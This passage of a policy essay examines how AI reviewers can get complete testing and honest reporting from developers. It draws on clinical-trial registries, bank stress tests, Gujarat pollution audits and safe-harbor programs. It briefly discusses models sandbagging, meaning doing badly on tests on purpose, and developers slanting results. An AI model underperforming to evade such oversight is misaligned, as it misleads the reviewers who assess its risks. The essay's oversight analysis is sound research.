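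Too strict a veto on internal use could prevent a developer from learning about its model at all. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When the company let some staff use it, they saw kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company uses this to argue for deploying models gradually, which suits its commercial interests, but staff did find the failures by using the model. If a reviewer could have responded by banning internal use for months, the staff who noticed the failures would have had a reason to call them minor.

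A reviewer doesn't need the same power at every checkpoint. It could require only notice when a large training run begins, allow staff limited and closely monitored use of the model, and keep the power to refuse wider internal access and public release. Under this system, Boeing would have had to tell every group at the FAA when it changed MCAS, but wouldn't have had to wait for permission each time. But a developer that expected its early notices to count against it at the final review would probably word them carefully too.

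## How can a reviewer secure full testing and detect slanted results?

Careful wording in a developer's reports does less damage if the reviewer has other ways to learn about the model. The reviewer can find out which tests the developer planned and ran, read records of what the model did, and run its own tests. Each safeguard prevents only some kinds of slanting.

### Fixed plans and a register of every test

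A developer can write a test plan before it sees any results. The plan would list the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the score that counts as dangerous. It would also specify when staff may remove a faulty task, so that they couldn't look for faults only in the tasks the model had completed.

A plan doesn't stop a developer from running the same test many times and reporting the best run. To prevent this, the reviewer needs a register in which the developer enters every test when it starts and later adds the result or the reason for stopping. In the payoff model, a safe AI model never fails the strong test, so the reviewer could conclude from a single failure in the register that the AI model was dangerous, however many passes the developer reported.

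Medical researchers have used such a register since about 2000. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, where they must state what a trial will measure before they know the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

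In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers could have chosen their main measure after seeing the results, the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they can't show registration caused the drop, because anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to add a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. They did find that later trials were no more likely to compare a treatment with a strong alternative, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Their sample was also small, with 55 trials from one funder.

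Medical researchers usually hope to find an effect, while an AI developer testing for dangerous abilities hopes to find none. Both can get the result they want more easily if they can choose the measure after the test.

A register is harder to enforce in AI than in medicine, because a developer can run a test overnight on its own computers and register it only if the result is good. Testing software could help by automatically creating an entry before it shows the model any tasks, but the developer could still write a similar test and run it without that software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, suggests tracking what a company uses its computing power for. The proposal acknowledges that this is technically difficult, and a short test would be much easier to hide than a large training run.

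A register could also discourage staff from exploring. People often discover dangers through unplanned tests, and they will run fewer of them if every bad result counts against the release. The rules could let staff label a test as exploratory and change a plan later, as long as each entry has a date and nobody can delete it. The reviewer would also need to require a basic set of tests, or a developer could keep bad results off its register by testing very little.

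### A minimum effort

A developer can follow its plan exactly and still get a misleadingly low score if the plan requires little effort. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. With ten attempts, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A reviewer could therefore set a minimum level of elicitation, including the number of attempts, the tools available to the model, and how much computing power and expert time the developer must use.

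Developers might then do only the minimum. The minimum would also become outdated as researchers find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. And hours are a poor measure of effort, because a team can spend a month adjusting its instructions to a model without trying very hard.

The reviewer could instead check the result by giving an outside team the same model for two weeks. If the outside team got a much higher score, the reviewer would reject the developer's test as too weak. But both teams might miss the same ability. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for sandbagging by examining the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

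### Results with and without safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add classifiers that block more of them. A test of a model with these safeguards may therefore measure its refusals more than its abilities. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 hacking tasks and completes 15 of the other 20. Its score is 15%, but if the refused tasks were no harder than the rest, an attacker who got around the refusals could expect it to complete about 75% of all the tasks.

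*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test each model with and without its safeguards and report both results. The result without safeguards estimates what someone could do after stealing the model or tricking it into helping. The result with safeguards helps show how well they work. If the unprotected model is dangerous but the protected one refuses reliably, the developer may be able to offer it safely through its own servers, but should not let people download it. If the unprotected model is harmless but the protected one still answers dangerous requests, release may be safe this time, but the developer needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable model.

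In early 2025, companies rarely published test results for their models both with and without safeguards. According to Bowen and colleagues, Google had reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models but had not said how often those versions still refused. OpenAI had reported both results for its o1 model. Outside testers mostly worked with models that had safeguards, possibly because the companies gave them no other versions.

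A developer can teach a model new abilities and refusals at the same time, so an unprotected version may not exist. The developer then has to make one for the test, and may do this badly. Meta reported testing models "without guardrails", but those models still refused some requests. The reviewer should ask how often the unprotected model refused. It could also compare the protected and unprotected versions on harmless tasks, where the unprotected one should do at least as well.

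### Raw outputs and repeat tests

A reviewer who can read the model's answers can see why it failed a task, which a score alone doesn't show. The model may have lacked the ability, refused, run out of time, or given a correct answer that the scoring software rejected.

A large test produces far more text than anyone can read, so it matters who picks the sample. Suppose a broken tool caused 5% of the failures. A reviewer who read 60 failed attempts chosen at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one caused by the tool. If the developer chose the 60, the reviewer might see none. Some answers will contain trade secrets or dangerous instructions, so the reviewer may have to read them on the developer's premises. Companies already handle sensitive documents in a similar way when they negotiate a merger.

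The reviewer can also repeat a test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, outside assessors usually repeat only tests whose results raise concerns, such as surprising results or those close to a threshold. The Forum says repeats often reveal mistakes in the original test, biased scoring or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in wording, but it gives no figures. It also warns that repeats take time and computing power, and that the assessor may need confidential information to reproduce the original conditions.

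Repeating a test once can reveal only a large slant. If the developer and the reviewer each gave a model a different set of 265 tasks of the same kind, and it completed about half of them, a gap of up to eight percentage points between the scores could easily be due to chance. A developer that lowered its reported score by three points would usually go undetected. But if the reviewer repeated tests on many releases and nearly always got higher scores than the developer, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

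A reviewer that repeats a developer's test with the same method will repeat its weaknesses. For example, if a biology quiz measures textbook knowledge, running it again won't show whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The reviewer therefore needs some tests of its own. It must also make sure that the developer sells the same model it submitted for testing. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers.

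### Secret questions and bank stress tests

A developer that knows the reviewer's questions in advance can train its model to fail them while leaving the dangerous ability mostly intact. Keeping the questions secret would prevent this. Banks and their supervisors have argued for years about similar secrecy.

Every year the Federal Reserve estimates how much the largest US banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and the estimate affects how much capital each bank must hold. For years, the Fed described the models behind these estimates only in broad terms. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in 2016 that banks with full knowledge of the models would "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test". Banks complained that they could prepare as well as possible and still fail the test unexpectedly.

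*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows that there are good arguments on both sides. In its model, a bank knows how a risky investment would do in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate. The bank wants to invest even when the investment is bad for society. If the regulator reveals beforehand that its estimate is good enough to pass, the bank invests even when it knows the estimate is too high. If the regulator keeps its estimate secret, the bank avoids the worst investments because they would probably fail the test. But it also avoids some good ones, in case the regulator underestimates them.

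The regulator can reduce this second problem by making the secret test easier to pass. If it can choose the pass mark, complete secrecy works better than complete openness. Revealing part of the information can work even better, for example when banks are very eager to take risks. In the 2020 version of the paper, Leitner and Williams also found that complete openness can be best if the regulator must use the same pass mark for very different banks.

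The Fed has since become more open. It revealed more about its models in 2019, though not everything. Banking groups sued in December 2024 to get more information and more say. In November 2025 the Fed invited the public to comment on the models themselves, in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The board approved the final rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The Fed will ask for comments every year and average each bank's results over two years.

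The averaging starts in 2028, 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, and the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the test. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains that the 2026 test still relied mostly on the previous year's models, so nobody can yet tell whether banks will exploit the new openness.

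An AI reviewer could publish the rules and keep only the questions secret, as exam boards do. The developer would know which abilities the reviewer would test, how much effort it would put into testing them and what score would count as dangerous. This would answer much of the banks' complaint without letting the developer train the model on the questions.

But test questions don't stay secret for long if the reviewer sends them to a model on the developer's computers, because staff can read them in the logs. The reviewer would have to keep writing new ones, which is expensive in fields such as biology, or use a system that hides the questions from the developer and the model from the reviewer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

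Secret questions can also contain mistakes, and a developer can't point out mistakes in questions it has never seen. If a developer appeals a refusal, the reviewer could show it the questions that decided the result and then stop using them.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

All these checks depend on a reviewer that wants to find the truth. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its own reviewer.

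Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors and close factories that broke the limits. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories studied.

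The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. Some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories. They chose about half of the factories at random for the new system, which ran for two years, and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

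- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

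Near the end of the second year, engineers also rechecked factories still under the old system. They found that auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. The table shows the readings for dust, one of the main air pollutants. "Just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| Dust readings | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
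|---|---|---|
| Old system, just under the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Old system, over the limit | 7% | 59% |
| New system, just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the new system still reported too many readings just under the limit, so the reform reduced false reporting without ending it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the incentives caused the improvement, rather than the new system attracting more honest firms.

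Factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

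They introduced the first three parts together, so they can't tell which mattered most. Readings under the new system rose sharply when the accuracy payments were added later. This suggests the payments helped, though other things could have changed at the same time. In 2015 Gujarat reformed its audits across the state, using software that assigns auditors at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

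### Who should choose and pay AI verifiers?

Several AI proposals would repeat the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law that lets the state approve up to five such organizations in a pilot program. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers under such plans. A verifier known to be strict could lose business to a more lenient one. The government could revoke a bad verifier's license, but a similar power held by Gujarat's regulator didn't keep the auditors honest.

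A federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 has the same weakness. Each large developer would hire its own auditor every year. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the audit would check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified.

A regulator could instead assign verifiers at random, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and repeat some of their tests. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and few organizations can test an advanced AI model. If only two can assess the risk of biological weapons, choosing between them at random won't add much independence. There are also few leading developers, though, so the regulator could repeat some tests on every major release.

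Paying AI verifiers for accuracy would be harder because two skilled testers may honestly get different scores, whereas engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. If verifiers earned more when their scores matched the regulator's, they might avoid new methods that could reveal more.

AI Frontiers instead favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk. This would give the insurer a reason to look for ordinary dangers. It would work less well for catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than its policy covers or its capital can pay. Brundage and colleagues see promise in having insurers or regulators pay auditors, but they don't recommend a particular arrangement because there is so little evidence.

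### How much access does an auditor need?

Even an independent auditor can only find problems in what it is allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Typical access | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks of queries to several versions of a model, some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Deliberate concealment; abilities that need skilled elicitation |
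| 2, moderate | Months of work with samples of test logs, internal safety documents and the model without safeguards | Cherry-picked results; policies that staff don't follow | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years of full access to models, records of computer use and relevant staff | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
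| 4, very high | Continuous access, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

They recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if companies and governments invested soon. They roughly estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 at least $1 million, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Many of the authors work for organizations that test AI models, so they could benefit if companies bought more audits.

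Auditors would need at least level 2 to catch selective reporting, one of the main problems a veto might cause. Anthropic's external review doesn't fully reach level 1, because the company doesn't promise its reviewers access to the model. Even at level 2, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A veto makes this assumption less safe, because it gives the company more to gain from deception.

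Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. If a developer wouldn't hand over the logs of a failed test, for instance, the auditor would assume the logs were damaging. But logs may include security secrets, which can justify a refusal, so someone independent would have to settle disputes.

### Scores that cluster just under a threshold

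The auditors in Gujarat reported so many readings just under the legal limit that the slant was evident. Economists call such a cluster bunching, and a reviewer can look for it in AI test scores.

The reviewer would collect scores from many releases, select those within, say, five percentage points of their thresholds, and count how many fall on each side. If honest scores were equally likely to land on either side, a large majority below the threshold would be suspicious. Suppose 15 of 20 scores fall below it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 4% of the time. If five of six scores fall below it, the figure is about 22%, so the reviewer couldn't conclude much.

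Slanting is also hard to detect when there are few scores. Suppose developers slant their results so that three-quarters of the scores near a threshold fall below it. With 20 scores, the reviewer has about a 62% chance of finding at least 15 below the threshold. With six scores, all six would have to fall below it to be similarly unusual, and the reviewer has an 18% chance of seeing that.

A developer releases only a few major models a year, and most of their scores won't be close to a threshold, so it could take years to collect 20 useful scores from one company. The reviewer could combine scores from several companies, but then it might not know which one was responsible for any slant. Several scores from the same model also provide less evidence than the same number from different models, because a team that tries too little on one test has probably done so on the others.

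Honest scores may not split evenly around the threshold either. A developer might reduce a model's dangerous abilities until it scored just under the threshold, then stop because further work would make the model less useful. It might also hold back models that scored above the threshold, so the reviewer would see only those below. Or the regulator might have set the threshold just above what most current models can do.

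Duflo and colleagues faced the same difficulty, because factories might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or officials might have set the limit where most factories could meet it. Repeat checks ruled out both explanations because they produced far fewer readings just under the limit than the auditors had reported. An AI reviewer could likewise repeat the tests behind a suspicious cluster, using its own questions and elicitation. If its scores also cluster just under the threshold, the original cluster is probably real, but if many are above it, the developers probably tested too gently or slanted their results.

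A developer that knew about this check could aim for a score well below the threshold instead of just under it. The reviewer should therefore also repeat some tests chosen at random, whatever their scores.

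## What makes it safer to record and report bad news?

Reviewers can use an outside test to find a score that is too low, but they depend on the developer's candor to learn about worries its staff never wrote down. Regulators can encourage candor by making the consequences milder for honest reports or harsher for concealment.

Suppose the developer in the payoff model has found a danger. It can quietly add the safeguard for 10 and release the AI model, which leaves it with 90. If it reports the danger and the reviewer imposes a delay that costs another 5, it ends up with 85, so concealment gains it only 5. If the reviewer has a one-in-five chance of discovering the concealment, any penalty above 25 makes honesty the better choice. But if the reviewer answers an honest report with a final refusal, concealment gains the developer 90, and the penalty would have to exceed 450, more than four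 times what the release is worth. A mild response to honest reports therefore lets a regulator deter concealment with penalties it could realistically impose.

### Confidential talks with bank examiners

US bank supervisors can usually keep their opinions and recommendations about a bank out of lawsuits. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the reasoning behind this "bank examination privilege" in *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992). Shareholders of Fleet/Norstar, a bank holding company, claimed that its officers had misled them about its bad loans during a property slump in New England. They wanted the examiners' reports and notes of interviews with bank staff.

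The court described supervision as a continuous exchange in which examiners comment and the bank responds. It thought neither side would be as frank if outsiders could read what they said. The exchange rarely ended in formal action. In 1991, the OCC supervised about 3,800 national banks and issued 83 cease-and-desist orders.

The bank examination privilege does not cover facts, so the court ordered the agencies to hand over the factual parts of the interview notes. A judge can also override the privilege after weighing how relevant the documents are, whether other evidence exists, how serious the case is and whether disclosure would make officials timid. The privilege belongs to the supervisor, as the OCC explained in a letter to another court, so a bank can't decide when to use it. Some states don't treat examination records as privileged, according to *Why the Bank Examination Privilege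 Doesn’t Work as Intended*.

A separate law protects the advice banks get from their lawyers. According to the law firm K&L Gates, most US courts hold that a company loses legal privilege toward everyone when it shows privileged papers to the government. Congress made an exception for banks in the U.S. Code's *Regulations governing insured depository institutions*, so a bank that gives privileged papers to its supervisor can still withhold them from anyone else.

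A similar law for AI would let a developer show its lawyers' analysis to a reviewer without giving it to future plaintiffs. The law would not settle whether the reviewer may demand that analysis. Bank supervisors say they can compel banks to hand over privileged documents, but NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* disputes this.

The court cited no measurement of how much candor the privilege produces, so the case for it rests on argument and long practice. Its drawback is easier to see, because secrecy keeps information from the people affected. The trial judge in the Fleet case, who had ordered the agencies to hand over the reports, complained that "Everybody has it at the bank, except the shareholders." Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could not see the 31 supervisory findings that were open when it failed. An AI reviewer that kept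 its concerns secret would also leave customers uninformed, along with people who never chose to use the model.

Bank supervisors are now trying to reduce that drawback. In August 2026 the OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) proposed releasing some older supervisory information and letting banks share more of it without asking first. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had proposed similar changes to its sharing rules in June, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). An AI reviewer could publish its decision and main test results immediately, and release its correspondence with the developer a year or two later, when the model is probably obsolete.

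### A year to fix the problem in private

The PCAOB, which inspects US auditors, uses confidentiality as a reward. It publishes the serious faults its inspectors find in individual audits. But by law it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality-control system private if the firm fixes them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months.

The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) lists what its staff consider. The firm must have made a well-designed change that addresses the criticism, and should normally have put it into practice by the deadline. Staff also consider whether the change worked. If the Board decides against the firm, it has 30 days to request a review by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The criticism becomes public unless the commission overturns the decision.

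The PCAOB does carry out this threat. On September 1, 2026, it published further parts of two old reports because the firms had not fixed the problems in time (PCAOB, 2026). Publication can hurt firms, especially small ones. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* examined 158 reports published from 2004 to 2012 and found that the number of published criticisms affected whether small US firms gave up their registration. Most clients that dismissed a firm did so within a year of publication.

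It is harder to tell how often firms fix the problems. The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a summer 2026 staff paper covering 34 firms, gives no overall rate, but it reports that first-time criticisms were far more likely than repeated ones to end in a favorable decision. In one of its examples of failure, only two of the seven partners responsible for reviewing audits attended a training course. In another, a firm merely asserted that "all staff exercise due professional care".

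An older PCAOB report covered small firms inspected between 2007 and 2010. Of the firms inspected twice, 55% had a significant fault in at least one audit at the first inspection and 36% at the second. This is a substantial improvement, but the figures count faulty audits, not private criticisms, and there was no comparison group. *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms’ Quality Control System Deficiencies* links failure to fix quality control problems to worse audits. None of this shows that firms would have fixed less if the PCAOB had published everything immediately.

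The process is also slow. According to PCAOB staff, the Board has taken between four months and three years after the 12-month period to decide whether a firm had fixed its problems. In January 2019 it published criticisms of KPMG from the 2014 and 2015 inspections. An AI developer could release several models in that time, so an AI regulator would need to give developers weeks, not a year, to fix problems. The regulator could use private warnings for weak procedures, such as poor record-keeping, but not for a dangerous model that people are already using.

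Private, cooperative supervision can also become lax without anyone outside noticing. For example, the four largest audit firms' inspection results suddenly improved in 2025. The CLS Blue Sky Blog commentary calculated that chance alone would produce an improvement that large only once in 14,000 times. Investors can't tell whether the auditors got better or the inspectors became more lenient.

Paying auditors for the faults they find could lead them to stop investing in better methods, as Bova et al. (2024) showed with a model in *Both eyes open*. In the model, AI companies can see how good an auditor is before they decide how safely to work, so a good auditor deters unsafe behavior, finds nothing to report and earns no reward. Bova et al. recommend that governments pay auditors unless there is evidence that they missed unsafe behavior they should have caught. The government would then need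 enough expertise to find what the auditors had missed.

### Confessing a mistake to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake a few weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA. The investigation revealed how little information the industry shared, which led the FAA to set up a confidential reporting program, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA has run the program, known as the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 1976.

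Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send NASA accounts of what went wrong. Analysts remove the names, look for hazards and warn the people who can fix them. The FAA promises not to ask who filed a report or use it to punish anyone. That promise doesn't cover information about crimes and accidents. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

The FAA may still learn about the mistake in another way and find that the pilot broke a rule. Even then, it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* sets out:

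- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names attached.

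These limits address the objection that an amnesty excuses negligence. The program first offered broader immunity, but the FAA thought this interfered with enforcement and narrowed the terms in 1979. A careless pilot can now use the waiver once but can't rely on it every year.

People have sent in more than two million reports, which shows that they find the terms attractive. The count doesn't show how many accidents the program has prevented, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported, and flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

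A reviewer with a veto has to know which model is dangerous, so it could not copy this system. NASA can remove the names because a warning about a confusing chart is as useful without them. AI developers could use a similar program to share lessons, such as that a common test had missed an ability. Its operator would have to keep the names from the veto holder. Some incidents would still be easy to trace because so few companies build advanced models.

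### Lower fines for companies that report themselves

The EPA, the US environmental regulator, offers a safe harbor, a rule that reduces or removes penalties for companies that find, report and fix a problem under set conditions. Under the 2000 version of its audit policy, a company has to report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and usually correct it within 60. If the company found the violation through systematic checks, the EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious it was. Otherwise, it reduces that part by 75%. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved through the violation.

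The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. It also excludes violations found through monitoring that the law already required, so it mainly rewards companies for looking further than they have to. That would help in AI, where a regulator can't list every useful test in advance.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if state law gave them immunity for what they reported. Leniency therefore seems to work best when companies also expect someone to check. In 2011 they found that regulators shifted inspections away from facilities that had reported their own violations. Those facilities later complied better and improved their environmental performance, which suggests that regulators were right to trust them. But facilities choose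 whether to report, so some may have improved because they already had better managers, not because of the policy.

The violations companies report may also be the less important ones. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that self-reported cases typically involved paperwork, while the EPA's own inspections turned up more emissions violations. An AI developer could likewise build a reputation for honesty by reporting late forms and missing signatures while saying nothing about a worrying test result.

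Brundage and colleagues propose a targeted safe harbor for AI that would protect outside researchers and auditors who act in good faith. An outsider who tricks a model into giving forbidden help may be breaking the company's terms of use, even if the aim is to warn the company. Under the proposal, auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and the rules should not leave nobody liable for harm. The safe harbor could lead to more independent evidence, but it would not make it safer for developers to report their own bad results.

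A safe harbor for AI developers could borrow from the EPA and the FAA by waiving the fine for a fault that a developer found in an optional test, reported within days and fixed. It should not cover repeated faults or let the developer keep using a dangerous model while fixing it. It should also leave injured people free to sue, because otherwise a developer that tested carelessly could escape responsibility by reporting quickly. Nobody has tried such a rule on AI developers, so the evidence for it comes from other industries.

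### Duties to keep records and tell the truth

Federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a US agency or to conceal an important fact from it by a trick or scheme, with up to five years in prison. Three newer sets of rules apply specifically to the developers of advanced AI models:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | The Commission can enforce the Act since August 2, 2026; joining the code is voluntary |
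| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Records | Keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years | Keep unredacted versions for at least five years | Code: keep safety documents for at least ten years |
| False statements | Banned, except for reasonable statements made in good faith | Banned | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission |
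| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle severe risks, and an anonymous channel at large developers | No section of its own | Protection under EU whistleblower law |

None of these rules requires a developer to keep a list of every safety test it runs, including those it abandons. The EU code comes closest to dealing with selective disclosure. Companies that sign it must give the Commission a report on each covered model by the time the model goes on the market, with at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples could reveal that a model kept refusing to answer, but would probably miss a fault that affected one answer in 20. The Commission can ask for more samples.

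SB 53 combines the two approaches. It penalizes false statements, but it also exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a developer can report an incident without giving the details to journalists and competitors. From 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of these reports that does not identify the companies. The good-faith exception protects honest mistakes, as well as the motivated reasoning described earlier if the resulting statement was reasonable.

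An AI law could also require a named executive to certify that the reviewer had received every relevant test result. This would make it harder for managers to blame one another. But if the executive were liable only for results they knew about, they would have a reason not to ask. It would be safer to make them certify that they had checked the computer logs and asked the testing staff for results missing from the report. US public companies have had a similar rule since 2002. Their chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts, and one who willfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. The rule came in with many other reforms, so it is hard to measure what certification achieved on its own.

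Whistleblowers can reveal things that appear in no record, such as a deleted test or an instruction to raise concerns only by phone. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, whistleblowers could often claim a share of the money the government recovered. The industries differ in other ways, but this is fairly good evidence that rewards encourage employees to expose fraud.

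None of the AI rules in the table offers such a reward. SB 53's special protection is also limited to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing severe risks. An engineer with other duties who comes across a hidden result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct and may not help if hiding the result breaks no rule.

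### Ways of refusing a release

The form of the veto also affects how much a developer loses by reporting bad news. One option is to separate the people who establish the facts from those who decide whether to veto. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but can't fine an airline or ground its planes, and the law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. An AI testing institute could similarly report what a model can do and leave the veto to an official outside the institute. Its staff would then feel less pressure to adjust their findings to fit the decision they wanted.

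As with risk reports, the developer would gain less, because its facts would still go to someone who could refuse the release. Information could also get lost between the two groups, as when Boeing told one group at the FAA about a design change but not another, so the fact-finders would have to pass on everything they learned. Separating the two jobs could plausibly make companies more candid, but nobody has measured whether it does.

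With conditional approval, the reviewer allows limited use, perhaps by a few hundred monitored customers, while the developer gathers more evidence or builds a safeguard. A developer with a borderline result loses less by reporting it if the reviewer is likely to limit the release rather than block it. But once the developer is earning money from the model, it has less reason to finish the work, and some drug companies were slow to run the follow-up trials the FDA required. The permission should therefore expire on a set date unless the developer supplies the evidence. Limited release makes little sense if the main danger is that somebody will steal the model or that it will cause harm inside the company.

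Fixed review deadlines limit how long a bad result can delay a release. In the payoff model, a developer that is allowed to release an untested model still chooses to test if a bad result would delay release by less than about a month. But deadlines can make the reviewer careless. After Congress introduced deadlines for drug reviews in 1992, the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before their deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that these drugs were more likely than others to be withdrawn for safety reasons or to need new warnings. The FDA disputed the finding.

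What happens when a review deadline passes matters as much as its length. If the developer may then release the model, it has a reason to answer the reviewer's questions slowly. The law could pause the deadline while the reviewer waits for answers, and could require a written decision instead of treating silence as permission. An overworked reviewer might then refuse by default, so the deadline would help developers only if the reviewer had enough staff to meet it.

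Appeals protect developers from mistaken refusals. In the earlier example, a developer facing a test that wrongly failed 5% of safe models lost 4 on average if refusals were final. If appeals corrected half of those errors quickly and cheaply, the average loss would fall to about 2. But a reviewer that expects every refusal to go to court may wait for stronger evidence, much as the Federal Reserve's staff did before criticizing Silicon Valley Bank. Lawyers would also shape what the developer writes down from the first day of the review. An appeal to a small panel of technical experts would probably do less damage than a full trial, particularly if the model stayed off the market until the panel decided.

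A final refusal gives the public the most protection if the reviewer is right, but it also gives the developer the strongest reason to keep bad results from the reviewer. A regulator could reduce this problem by reserving final refusals for models that no available safeguard can make safe, and for developers caught hiding results. Most developers who report bad results could then expect a short delay while they fix the model.

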